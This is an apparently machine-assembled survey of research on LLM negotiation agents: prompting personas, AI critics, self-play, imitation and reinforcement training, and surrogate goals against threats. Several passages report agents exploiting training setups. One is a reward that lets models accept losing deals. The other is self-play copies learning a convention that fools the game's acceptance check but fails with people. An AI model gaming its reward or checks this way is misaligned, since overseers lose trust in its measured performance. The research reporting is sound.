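A vaguer instruction can backfire. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared cooperative and selfish personas in a social dilemma about two partners in crime. Qwen3-235B cooperated 7.2% of the time with the cooperative persona and 79.8% with the selfish one. Grok 4.20 showed the same reversal less strongly, and it appeared in both models at every payoff scale tested. This is probably because "cooperative" could mean helping the other suspect or helping the police.

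Instructions about specific conduct may work more reliably. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models negotiated contracts as customers and suppliers and could later break them. Telling the models not to break a contract unilaterally, or that they would deal with each other repeatedly, substantially reduced breaches. The models also earned less, because much of their earlier advantage had come from breaking contracts. Most other additions to the prompt had no significant effect on breaches.

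### Reasoning about the other side's interests

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, combined cooperative instructions with guided reasoning in a six-party negotiation. In the main game, a company wants to build a sports complex and has to settle five issues, such as environmental damage and compensation for other cities. The other parties include an environmental group and a funder with a veto. There are 720 possible deals, and each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total score. After 24 turns, the company makes a final proposal, which succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the funder.

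Abdelnabi and colleagues told cooperative agents to accommodate others and to prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal. When all six agents were cooperative copies of GPT-4, 81% of games succeeded. Success fell to 57% when one party that wanted restrictions on the project was told to maximise its own score, and to 27% when the company was told to do so. But the cooperative groups satisfied all six parties in only 33% of games, so in almost half of their games the successful proposal left one party below its minimum.

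The 81% success rate also depended on making each agent reason privately before speaking, by inferring the others' preferences, choosing a proposal and planning its next move. Success fell to 60% without the step about preferences, and to 25% without any guided reasoning. When agents also had to calculate their scores for earlier proposals and generate several candidate proposals, success dropped to 15%, apparently because they favoured candidates that suited themselves. Each result comes from about 20 games, so the gap between 81% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

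*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o Mini and several open models and confirmed that guided reasoning helps. GPT-4o Mini succeeded in 30% of games without it and in 70% to 80% with each of five combinations of steps. However, removing the step about the others' preferences lowered success only from 80% to 70%, a difference of one game out of ten.

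Their results also show that agreement alone is a poor guide to which steps to keep, because a conciliatory agent needs to calculate earlier scores to avoid agreeing to a loss. The combination with 80% success left out this calculation, and about 11% of its proposals were below the proposing agent's own minimum. With the calculation included, success was 70% and only 2% to 3% of proposals were below the minimum.

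The reproduction contradicted the claim that the game tests communication and negotiation. When García and colleagues had the company's agent make a proposal without talking to anyone, it succeeded in 90% of games, compared with 80% after a full negotiation. The public description reveals many preferences, such as the environmental group's opposition to permanent damage. The program also automatically accepts any proposal that meets the other agents' minimums, without having them vote. The low success rate with a greedy company may therefore be due to one agent making greedier proposals, with the bargaining contributing little.

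García and colleagues also argue that the agents have no collective reason to improve an acceptable deal, since 62 of the 77 acceptable deals are Pareto optimal. This claim is too strong, because Pareto-optimal deals can have different total scores. In their analysis of the main game, the average score per party ranges from 51.5 to 69.8.

The car-sale experiment is a better test of whether understanding the other side helps, because both agents had to agree. When Cosentino and colleagues gave each agent a ranked list of the other's priorities, the combined score in completed deals rose from 1.10 to 1.15, while the failure rate stayed about the same (13% and 14%). If failures count as zero, the average rose from about 0.95 to 0.99. Accurate information about the other side helped slightly, unlike the template that made agents state a concession and a demand.

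The results of one prompt in the MIT competition suggest that more thorough preparation might help. The prompt told the agent to privately work out its own goals and walk-away point, assess the counterpart's likely priorities and compare strategies. Vaccaro and colleagues report that it earned the most points in the contract negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value. Counterparts also rated it second-highest of all the agents. But this was one prompt, selected for its success, and nobody removed its parts one by one to find out which helped.

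### Manner and offers

A prompt can change how an agent talks without changing the deals it gets. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace in its San Francisco office, where Claude agents bought and sold on behalf of employees. Some employees asked their agents to negotiate politely, others aggressively. According to the blogger dgallitelli, one agent kept up an "exasperated cowboy" persona throughout. But VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Because there were only 186 deals and employees chose the styles themselves, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

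Recording offers separately from messages lets researchers distinguish changes in what agents offer from changes in how they speak. Eom and Khandwekar did this and found that their cooperative buyers paid much higher prices as well as speaking politely.

An agent's manner may affect human partners independently of its choices. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), people played games with agents that had different personalities. In most of the games, they cooperated 70.6% of the time with the agreeable agent and 54.5% with the extraverted one. The agents' choices don't fully explain how people responded. The neurotic agent cooperated least, yet people cooperated with it somewhat more than with the extraverted agent, although that difference may be due to chance. A prompt that changes only an agent's tone could therefore affect its negotiations with people, even if it makes no difference when two models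 bargain.

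## AI critics and self-play

Unlike a fixed prompt, some methods respond to how negotiations turn out. Researchers have built loops in which a model bargains, receives a judgement of the result and tries again. The judgement may be given as advice in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or used to select good transcripts for fine-tuning.

These methods have greatly raised deal rates in models that often failed to finish a negotiation. In models that already closed nearly every deal, they have mostly improved one side's terms and worsened the other's, because the advice or filtering was usually based on only one side's result.

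### A critic between rounds

Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, asked whether models could teach each other to bargain with little human help. Their game is the sale of a balloon. The seller always opens at $20 and the buyer at $10, so sensible play ends somewhere in between. The loop has four steps:

1. Two models haggle until a third, the moderator, judges that they have agreed or given up.
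2. A critic reads one player's past transcripts and the advice it has already had, then writes three suggestions for getting a better price. The critic runs on the same model as the player it advises.
3. The suggestions and the old transcripts go into that player's prompt, and it negotiates again.
4. The opponent, always GPT-3.5, starts afresh with no memory and no advice.

The suggestions were stock haggling tactics, such as stressing the balloon's quality or acting surprised at an offer. The table shows the average price sellers got over 500 games, with and without advice.

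| Seller | No advice | Critic's advice | Advice written by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude-instant | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
| Claude-v1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

The human advice was three tips drawn at random from a list of ten, so it did not depend on the game just played. It worked about as well as the critic's advice, which suggests that reading the transcript did little to improve what the critic said. Much of the effect may have come from just telling the seller to push harder.

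Some models couldn't use the critic's advice. Cohere's model didn't understand the game, and as a seller it refused $10 and then accepted $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 understood the game but repeated its old strategy whatever the critic suggested. Claude-instant improved for one round at most, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3 could improve over several. Buyers were harder to help than sellers. Advice lowered the average price by only $0.20 and $0.50 for the two weaker models, compared with $1.20 for Claude-v1.3 and $3.00 for GPT-4. These results fit Bergemann and colleagues' argument that the base model's strategic reasoning limits what any such method can achieve.

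Fu and colleagues then ran the loop 200 times, with five rounds in each run. Sellers got higher prices but closed fewer and fewer sales, and buyers who pushed the price down also lost more deals. GPT-4 had the best combination of price and deal rate. The average price covers only completed sales, which may exaggerate the improvement.

The game has no reservation values, so the loss from failed sales can't be measured. But suppose the balloon is worth $10 to the seller and $20 to the buyer, and a seller that used to close every sale at $16 now closes 90% of them at $17. Its average gain rises from $6 to $6.30. The seller has improved by the critic's standard, even though the average joint surplus has fallen from $10 to $9.

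### Later loops

The models in that experiment are long out of date, and later work suggests that leaving past games in the prompt does little by itself. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiated the same sale 20 times with their earlier games in the prompt, and their results mostly stagnated.

Liu, Wang and colleagues then had the agent draft five replies before each message, each based on a different strategy. The agent played out the rest of the negotiation for each reply against a model imitating the opponent, and sent the reply that earned the most in simulation. It consistently outperformed opponents that used the critic method of Fu and colleagues.

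In a second game, the same approach helped both sides. One player held 25 units of a resource worth 0.5 points each to it and 5 units of another worth 2.5 points each. The other player's holdings and values were the mirror image, so swapping 25 units of one resource for 25 of the other would gain each player 50 points. The combined value was highest when both agents used simulation, although each chose replies only for its own reward. Pursuing one's own gain more skilfully can therefore raise the joint surplus when there is a good trade to find, unlike in the balloon sale, where the agents bargained only over price.

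Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues (2025), in *NegotiationGym*, kept the critic but let it advise both sides. Copies of GPT-4o haggled over a laptop, and after each negotiation the critic could add one sentence of strategy to an agent's prompt. With a limit of ten turns, advising only the seller led to many failed negotiations, while advising both sides led to the fewest. Mangla and colleagues call the faster agreement an emergent by-product, because the agents didn't know about the limit. A simpler explanation is that the critic's prompt told it to focus on reaching a good deal faster whenever a negotiation had failed. Each condition also had only 20 negotiations.

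Feedback can also be based on what a deal delivers after the parties sign it. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares, and a program then carries out their agreements as far as the exporters' capacity allows. An agent that kept lessons from these outcomes raised its score on an index of economic health from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 episodes. A version that carried nothing over between episodes reached 65.2. In a separate comparison, an agent with an ordinary reasoning prompt reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1, so a critic that counted only agreements would have overrated it.

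### MERIT

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, proposed feedback based on how well a deal serves the agent. In their fuller version, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the buyer's score is

score = 1.01 × surplus + 0.88 × power + 1.10 × match

Surplus is the buyer's share of the surplus. Power is how far the buyer has moved the seller from the first asking price (0) towards the seller's cost (1). Match is the similarity between the item bought and the item wanted, from 0 to 1. Oh and colleagues set the weights with a survey in which people compared pairs of transcripts from the buyer's point of view. The combined score predicted the respondents' choices better than profit alone did.

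The buyer's prompt contains the formula and instructions to guess the seller's cost, estimate the score as the negotiation goes on, push for a low price and avoid a failed deal. Despite its name, the method uses no critic and no second attempt.

The match term strongly favours closing a deal. If a seller has a cost of 100 and first asks for 160, and the buyer's limit is 140, buying the right item at 120 scores 2.20. Buying it at 140 leaves the buyer no better off than no deal but still scores 1.40, whereas a failed negotiation scores zero. Even a price of 150, a loss of 10, scores about 1.00. Only a separate instruction to stay within the budget rules out such a purchase, so the formula alone would make a buyer accommodate the seller at its own expense.

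Oh and colleagues compared MERIT with a prompt that asks the buyer to reason before acting. In sales of a single item, MERIT raised the deal rate of Gemini-1.5-Flash from 63.2% to 99.8% and that of GPT-3.5 from 86.9% to 99.1%. For six newer models, the average deal rate rose only slightly, from 96.4% to 96.6%. When buyers could choose among several items, the newer models' average rose from 92.0% to 96.1%, mostly because one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, improved from 65.3% to 86.6%.

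For the stronger models, what changed was the price. These are the single-item results before and after adding MERIT:

| Buyer | Deal rate | Average price | Buyer's profit per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6% → 99.1% | $278.6 → $270.1 | $22.5 → $30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% → 99.8% | $286.7 → $276.9 | $14.4 → $24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8% → 99.8% | $295.0 → $281.5 | $6.1 → $19.6 |

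Oh and colleagues don't report joint surplus. But nearly every sale closed with or without MERIT, so the buyers' extra profit must have come almost entirely from the sellers.

The formula may not even be what helped. Oh and colleagues also tried a plain prompt that told the buyer to consider the seller's likely minimum price, its flexibility and its probable reaction. In single-item sales, this raised GPT-4o's score from 1.12 to 1.64, compared with 1.61 for MERIT. (Gemini wrote the plain prompt after seeing transcripts of buyers using MERIT, so the two methods aren't independent.)

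### Filtered self-play

Liao and colleagues used filtered self-play, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. Each cycle of 500 games produced 1,000 transcripts, one from each player's side, and they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the transcripts with above-average rewards.

They did this separately for three objectives: the player's own score, the sum of both scores, and the player's own score minus the partner's. For the first two, they also had crowdworkers, paid mainly by the point, play against the models. The table shows results before and after training. The last column is the mean score divided by the agreement rate.

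| Objective and partner | Mean score | Agreement rate | Score per agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own score, with a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Own score, with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 6.0 → 6.4 |
| Joint score, with a copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 10 → 13 |
| Joint score, with people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 14 → unknown |

Scores rose 14- to 17-fold in games with copies of the model and 2.5- to 6-fold in games with people. Under the own-score objective, almost all of the gain came from completing more games. An agreement was worth about 6 points to the model both before and after training. These figures are rough because the early scores are rounded and rest on few agreements, but Liao and colleagues reached the same conclusion another way. In games with people, the correlation between training cycles and scores was 0.29 overall and −0.04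 among games that ended in agreement. Among completed games between copies, it was still 0.34, so the copies got somewhat better at dividing the items, but only with each other.

The model mainly learned to follow the rules and stay consistent. Before training, it made formal errors in 14% of own-score games and 56% of joint-score games. Afterwards, it made them in less than 1%. The share of messages that misstated values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted the agreement fell from about a quarter to about 5%.

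Joint-score training improved the deals between copies by around 30% per agreement, but the 13-fold rise in agreements contributed far more. With people, the few agreements that the untrained model reached were already close to the average maximum of 15 points, because its partners suggested good divisions. The score peaked at 11.6 and had begun to fall by the tenth cycle, when the 64.0% agreement rate was measured. Joint-score training also made the conversations longer, and people sometimes missed part of a long message and entered a conflicting division.

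A much shorter procedure gave most of the same benefit. After fine-tuning on 300 successful games between people, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.8 points with human partners under the own-score objective. Two cycles of self-play raised this to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. When the starting transcripts came from GPT-4 instead, the score rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then dropped to 3.6.

### What the filter keeps

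Liao and colleagues' own-score filter became stricter as the model improved. In the first cycle, the average score was 0.4, so the filter kept any agreement that gave the player at least one point. With an average of 5.8, it would drop a player that settled for 5 points and keep one that took 8 and left its partner 3. An own-gain reward can produce the same shift from closing deals to harder bargaining under GRPO. But the filter never keeps a failed game, which may be why agreement between copies stayed high while the sellers in the balloon game lost more and more sales.

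Under the joint objective, both transcripts from a game earn the same reward, so the filter keeps or drops them together and a player gains nothing by pressing its partner for concessions. After training on the joint score, 89.6% of outcomes between copies of the model were Pareto optimal, compared with 46.0% after training on the player's own score.

One comparison in the MERIT experiments would come out differently depending on the objective. Oh and colleagues also tested a program that raises the buyer's offer in equal steps from 50% to 100% of its budget, regardless of what the seller does. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the buyer, this schedule closed only 67.1% of sales but earned $40.6 per attempt, twice as much as MERIT, which closed 99.8%. A critic or filter that scored the buyer's profit would rank the schedule higher despite the deadlocks, while one that scored joint surplus would almost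 certainly rank MERIT higher.

### Copies and strangers

Under the strictly competitive objective, each player's reward was its own score minus its partner's. Any uneven division leaves one player below zero, and that player would do better to refuse. This left so few games with a positive reward for the filter to keep that Liao and colleagues also kept agreements that ended in a tie.

The model then began to end games by entering the items its partner should receive instead of its own. For example, two copies might agree to split three hats, two for the first player and one for the second. The first enters one and the second enters two, and the program accepts the entries because they add up to three. But when a human partner is due one hat, the human and the model both enter one, and the deal fails because the entries add up to only two. Agreement between copies rose during training, but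 about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal, and the model didn't improve against GPT-4 either.

Self-play does not correct such a habit, because the partner always shares it. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no single strategy is best against every opponent in their games. Their proof uses an extreme example of the same problem, an opponent that accepts an offer only if it comes with one particular message.

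*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of an untrained model also tend to make the same choice, which helps when they need to match and hurts when they need to take different roles. In the MERIT experiments, most models closed more deals with partners from the same developer.

For strong current models, though, familiarity seems to matter little in simple bargaining. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max with each other in their supply-chain game, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 as a seller against a copy of itself and 0.513 against another model.

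Models that cooperate with their copies can still stop cooperating when the partner is less cooperative. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with their copies in a prisoner's dilemma, but every pairing with a smaller model that defected ended in mutual defection. The larger models weren't necessarily at fault, since it is reasonable to defend oneself against a defector. But evaluators can't tell from a high self-play score how a model will treat a partner that starts a conflict.

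## Imitation training and its effect on deals

When Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to divide items with people, most of the improvement came from imitating 300 successful human games, before any self-play. But a model that copies transcripts also picks up the negotiators' habits, which may not suit its next partner. Two open models that copied a stronger model's price negotiations roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but one of them then failed to close half of its feasible sales.

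### Copying DeepSeek-R1

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in two stages. In the first, they had DeepSeek-R1 play both sides of their price game and fine-tuned the Qwen models on a filtered set of the transcripts. They removed DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning from earlier turns but kept it in the message to be imitated, so the Qwen models had the same information as in a live negotiation and still practised reasoning before each reply.

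In the second stage, the fine-tuned models negotiated against GPT-4.1, playing buyer or seller at random. GRPO compared eight attempts at each scenario and adjusted the fine-tuned models' weights accordingly. Bergemann and colleagues kept the opponent fixed so that the task would not change during training.

The researchers tested each model before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning, against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, neither of which was used in training. Each version played both roles in 400 scenarios where a good deal was possible and 400 where none was, for 19,200 negotiations in total. The table shows the results at each stage, in order, for the scenarios where a good deal was possible.

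| Model and role | Opponent | Deal rate (%) | Surplus share in completed deals (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 70.0 → 86.3 → 69.8 | 22.4 → 40.8 → 20.4 |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 66.8 → 79.3 → 69.5 | 11.2 → 36.1 → 11.6 |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 80.0 → 70.3 → 78.3 | 32.5 → 60.6 → 31.7 |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 70.3 → 56.5 → 68.5 | 24.8 → 64.8 → 26.1 |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 97.3 → 71.8 → 95.5 | 23.3 → 44.8 → 22.0 |
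| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 95.3 → 64.3 → 93.5 | 13.0 → 36.8 → 13.0 |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3 → 49.3 → 99.0 | 39.4 → 58.0 → 40.2 |
| 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5 → 41.0 → 95.5 | 33.2 → 61.0 → 37.8 |

Imitation training raised the surplus share in all eight rows and lowered the deal rate in six. Before training, the 14B model closed a deal in nearly every negotiation, but on poor terms. Afterwards, it held out for better terms and often ended without a deal.

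Suppose the 14B seller meets GPT-4.1 in 100 feasible sales, each with a joint surplus of 40. Before training, the pair realises 3,890 of the possible 4,000, with about 1,533 going to the seller and 2,357 to GPT-4.1. After imitation training, the total falls to 1,970, with 1,143 for the seller and 827 for GPT-4.1. The seller gets a larger share of the surplus from completed sales, but so many sales fail that both sides end up worse off. The real loss would be smaller if the failed sales were mostly those with little to gain, but the deal rate showed no steady trend from cheap items to expensive ones.

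The exception is the 8B buyer, which initially failed to close about a third of feasible deals. Imitation improved both its deal rate and its share. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a model this weak mainly learned to negotiate coherently. That explanation fits the buyer, but as a seller the same model started with a somewhat higher deal rate and closed fewer deals after imitation.

The two students also ended up with similar shares, as one would expect of two copies of the same negotiator. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B and 14B models took 41% and 45% as buyers, and 61% and 58% as sellers. The 8B buyer had apparently learned to scale its offers to the value of the item rather than memorise prices. When it faced o3-mini over items in the lowest fifth of buyer limits, its share rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, close to the 40.3% it took in the highest fifth.

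The students seem to have been less successful at copying when to settle. DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with a copy of itself, which may have responded to firmness by conceding at the right moment. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini might not respond the same way, and it may be easier for a small model to copy a refusal than the judgement behind it.

### What reinforcement learning undid

The second stage brought the 14B seller's deal rate back to 99.0% against GPT-4.1, and its surplus share back to about where it began. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which was

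reward = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × successful execution + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

The first two terms measure whether the agent's commands are well formed and run without errors. Consistency drops if the agent accepts an offer worse than one it has already refused, or proposes a deal worse than one the other side has already rejected. Each term ranges from 0 to 1. The surplus share counts as zero if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a loss.

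Suppose the trained model is a seller with a minimum of 100, facing a buyer who will pay up to 140. In four well-formed attempts, it accepts 110 twice and walks away twice. Each sale earns a reward of 1.75 (1.5 for good conduct and 0.25 for capturing a quarter of the surplus), and each walk-away earns 1.5. GRPO gives the sales an advantage of +1 and the walk-aways −1, so accepting becomes more likely.

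When no good deal exists, accepting a loss and walking away can both earn a reward of 1.5, because steady concessions that end in a bad deal still pass the consistency check. GRPO then favours neither, as in the earlier example of a buyer who pays 120 with a limit of 100. Training therefore encourages the model to accept good deals but doesn't discourage it from accepting bad ones.

The results for the 8B seller in scenarios with no good deal fit this account. Before training, it made a deal in 4.0% of them against either opponent. Imitation cut this to 0.5% against GPT-4.1 and 0.25% against o3-mini, so copying DeepSeek-R1 had made the model better at refusing bad deals as well as worse at closing good ones. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 4.0% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini. The 6.5% represents 26 negotiations, compared with 16 before training, and the difference could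 be chance. The 14B seller, trained on the same reward, never went above 0.25%. This is hard to attribute to size alone, because Bergemann and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights in the 14B model and gave it a weaker penalty for drifting from its imitation-trained version. Buyers rarely made such deals at any stage.

The reward flaw can't explain everything, though. The reward's last term was meant to increase the model's average share over all feasible negotiations, with failures counted as zero.

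| Role against GPT-4.1 | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B buyer | 15.7% | 35.2% | 14.2% |
| 8B seller | 26.0% | 42.5% | 24.8% |
| 14B buyer | 22.7% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| 14B seller | 38.3% | 28.6% | 39.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised the 14B seller's average share, because the seller had been deadlocking so often that closing more sales outweighed getting worse terms. In the other three roles, the model's average share fell by a third or more against the opponent it had trained with. A bias towards closing deals cannot explain the 8B buyer's fall, since it closed fewer deals after this stage than before.

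Something else in the training must have made the models return towards their old behaviour. One possible cause is the three conduct terms, which make up 1.5 of the 2.5 available points and can be earned in full without a deal. Nobody has tested this explanation. Penalising losses would fix the problem in the no-deal scenarios, but it may not be enough to preserve what the models gained from imitation.

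### Copying computed choices

A model can also imitate choices calculated from a formula instead of those made by a negotiator. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) calculated ideal choices in a social dilemma and fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce them. One version learned from self-interested choices, and the other from choices that also reflect a Kant-inspired moral rule, to act as you would want everyone to act.

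The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. A model must give a full plan: what to do if it moves first, how to answer cooperation and how to answer defection. The self-interested formula maximises the model's expected points, on the assumption that the other player behaves like people in an earlier experiment, who cooperated 33% of the time when moving first, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection. The moral formula maximises

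½ × expected points + ½ × points if the other player used the same plan

In one training problem, two cooperators get 81 points each and two defectors get 38 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the cooperator with 34. The expected score is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 for cooperating first and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 for defecting first. A self-interested player would therefore cooperate when moving first but defect in response to cooperation, because 90 is more than 81. Two players using this plan would average 62 each, but they would get 81 each if they returned cooperation. The moral formula gives 65.3 to the plan that returns cooperation and 56.6 to the one that exploits it.

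Lu and colleagues trained each version on 400 problems with different payoffs, along with the worked reasoning. For most problems, they chose payoffs for which other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would lead to a different answer. They then tested the models in this dilemma and in two games not in the training set. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who either returns part of the proceeds or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split of 100 points, and if the other rejects it, both get 10. The table gives averages over six sets of payoffs per game.

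| | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% | 30% |
| Repays cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% | 31% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% | 33% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% | 91% |

GPT-4o already cooperated almost every time, so moral training had little room to raise cooperation. Self-interested training made a large difference, but when Lu and colleagues only prompted GPT-4o to be self-interested, it still repaid cooperation every time.

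The last row is the most relevant to deadlock. At the most unequal split, the responder can take 15 points or reject the offer and get 10. Untrained GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time, the moral version 2% and the self-interested version never. Each rejection leaves the responder 5 points worse off and lowers the joint total by 80. Accepting is the better choice under both formulas, so the models had learned something else. (OpenAI's o3-mini, without this training, almost never cooperated in the dilemma but accepted every unequal split.) One possible cause is that the self-interested training answers always met defection with defection. That reply earns more points in the dilemma, but retaliating in the ultimatum game means giving up points to punish the other player, which looks like spite.

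Two copies of either version bargaining with each other would have avoided the problem, because both versions always proposed an equal split, but a greedy partner would have exposed it. The finding for the moral version is also fragile. Prompting GPT-4o to be moral lowered its acceptance of unequal splits to 52% without any fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned version accepted 86% of them when Lu and colleagues left the description of the agent's identity out of the training prompts. They conclude that these identity cues had limited impact, which is hard to believe for acceptance rates.

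Lu and colleagues also had pairs of models set prices as competing sellers for 300 rounds, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Under a prompt that stressed long-run profit, pairs of GPT-4o set an average price of 1.84, compared with 1.73 for the self-interested version and 1.64 for the moral version. High prices would have benefited the sellers jointly at their customers' expense, so the moral version, which was trained on a cooperative principle, cooperated least with its rival. Each condition had only three runs.

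In another test, about self-driving cars, the self-interested version rated its willingness to buy a car that minimises total deaths at 87.5 out of 100 if it was riding with a coworker, but at 20 if it was riding with a family member. The moral version gave about 66 in both cases. So training on a small dilemma can change choices in quite different settings. But none of these tests involved an exchange of offers, so they can't show how either version would bargain.

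### Demonstrations with and without refusals

The clearest evidence that the choice of training examples matters comes from a donation game. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) gave one agent $100 and told it to keep as much as it could, while another agent asked for money for a cause. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant tries to persuade someone and almost never has to decline anything. When the model held the money, it gave away 12% on average before this training and 84% after. Its chance of conceding something in its first reply rose from 14% to 71%.

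Sadab and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in the opposite direction. It had been giving away 95% of the money, usually within three turns. They fine-tuned it on 842 replies by two Grok models, taken only from games in which those models gave nothing. The fine-tuned model gave away 1% of the money and refused every request in 98% of its games.

These are large effects from ordinary fine-tuning, although each comes from a single model and training recipe. Sadab and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on persuasion dialogues that included refusals, so they can't be sure that the missing refusals caused the collapse. The game also has no deal that benefits both sides, so refusing everything is the best policy there, whereas in a sale it would prevent any deal.

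Models also learn habits from human transcripts. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on people's negotiations in Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, brought models' tactics closer to human ones, though the models still used reassurance differently. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained a model to imitate people, and it compromised too readily. Other researchers have had models imitate cooperative play in the Red-Black Game.

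Whether imitation reduces deadlock therefore depends on which negotiators are in the transcripts and which transcripts the developer keeps. For conciliatory bargaining, the examples need to show negotiators closing good deals and turning down bad ones. Keeping only agreements would remove the refusals, and the toughest negotiators' best results alone would lack the concessions that close a difficult sale.

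## Training responses to threats

Most negotiation games contain no threats. A player can refuse an offer or walk away, but it can't accept a loss in order to hurt the other side, so these games can't teach a model how to respond to someone who does. How a model haggles over price is also a poor guide to how it behaves under threat, since models that rarely deadlock over a sale still escalated in nearly all of Payne's simulated crises.

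Researchers have done little to train responses to threats directly. The main attempt aims to make threats harmless to their target if carried out, rather than to make them rarer or help models resist them. Developers give an agent a surrogate goal, something the agent's owner doesn't care about but the agent protects as if the owner did. They hope that other people will then threaten the surrogate goal instead of the owner's real interests.

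### How a surrogate goal works

Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on attack adverts unless a business suspends its marketing campaign. Suspending the campaign would cost the business $300, and the adverts would do $500 of damage. If the business has an AI agent that gives in to such threats 80% of the time, the business loses an average of 0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × $500, or $340, per threat.

The owner now makes the agent care exactly as much about the rival burning $100 of its own money as about the rival spending $100 on attack adverts. The rival can then threaten to burn the money.

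| | Cost to the business | Cost to the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent gives in | $300 | $0 |
| Agent refuses and the rival runs the adverts | $500 | $100 |
| Agent refuses and the rival burns the money | $0 | $100 |

If the agent still gives in 80% of the time, the average loss falls to $240. The rival is no worse off, because it has the same chance of getting its way and pays the same $100 when it fails.

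This works only if the agent responds to both threats in the same way. If it noticed that burning money does no harm and refused every time, the rival would gain nothing from that threat and would go back to the adverts.

Extortion still costs the business $240 per threat. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann acknowledges this limit and presents the idea as a way to avoid the worst outcomes, alongside other defences. Baumann's example is a woman who fears death threats and makes herself care about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems.

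### Four ways to give a model a surrogate goal

The first experiment with surrogate goals in language models came out in April 2026. The researchers used burning money as the surrogate goal and compared four methods:

1. **A prompt.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 like a threatener spending $1,000 to harm the user. They also tell it to behave normally in every other situation.
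2. **End-to-end fine-tuning.** The researchers collect answers to ordinary threats, then train the model to give the same answers when the threat is to burn money.
3. **Three separate steps.** The model first checks whether someone is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrites the scenario with an ordinary threat that costs the threatener the same amount. It then answers the rewritten scenario under its normal instructions.
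4. **Three steps with a fine-tuned translator.** This works like the third method, but the researchers train the model that does the rewriting.

The three-step methods run each step in a separate context, so the model sees only the instructions and text for that step. At the last step, it sees nothing about burning money or surrogate goals, so it can't reason that the threat is harmless. If the translation is accurate, the model will respond as it would to any ordinary threat, however erratic those responses are. With the single prompt, the model has to work out how it would have answered a different threat. It also sees the special instructions during unrelated tasks, such as maths problems.

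This is a good argument for separate contexts, but the researchers didn't isolate the effect of this choice. A single prompt that led the model through the same three stages might have worked just as well.

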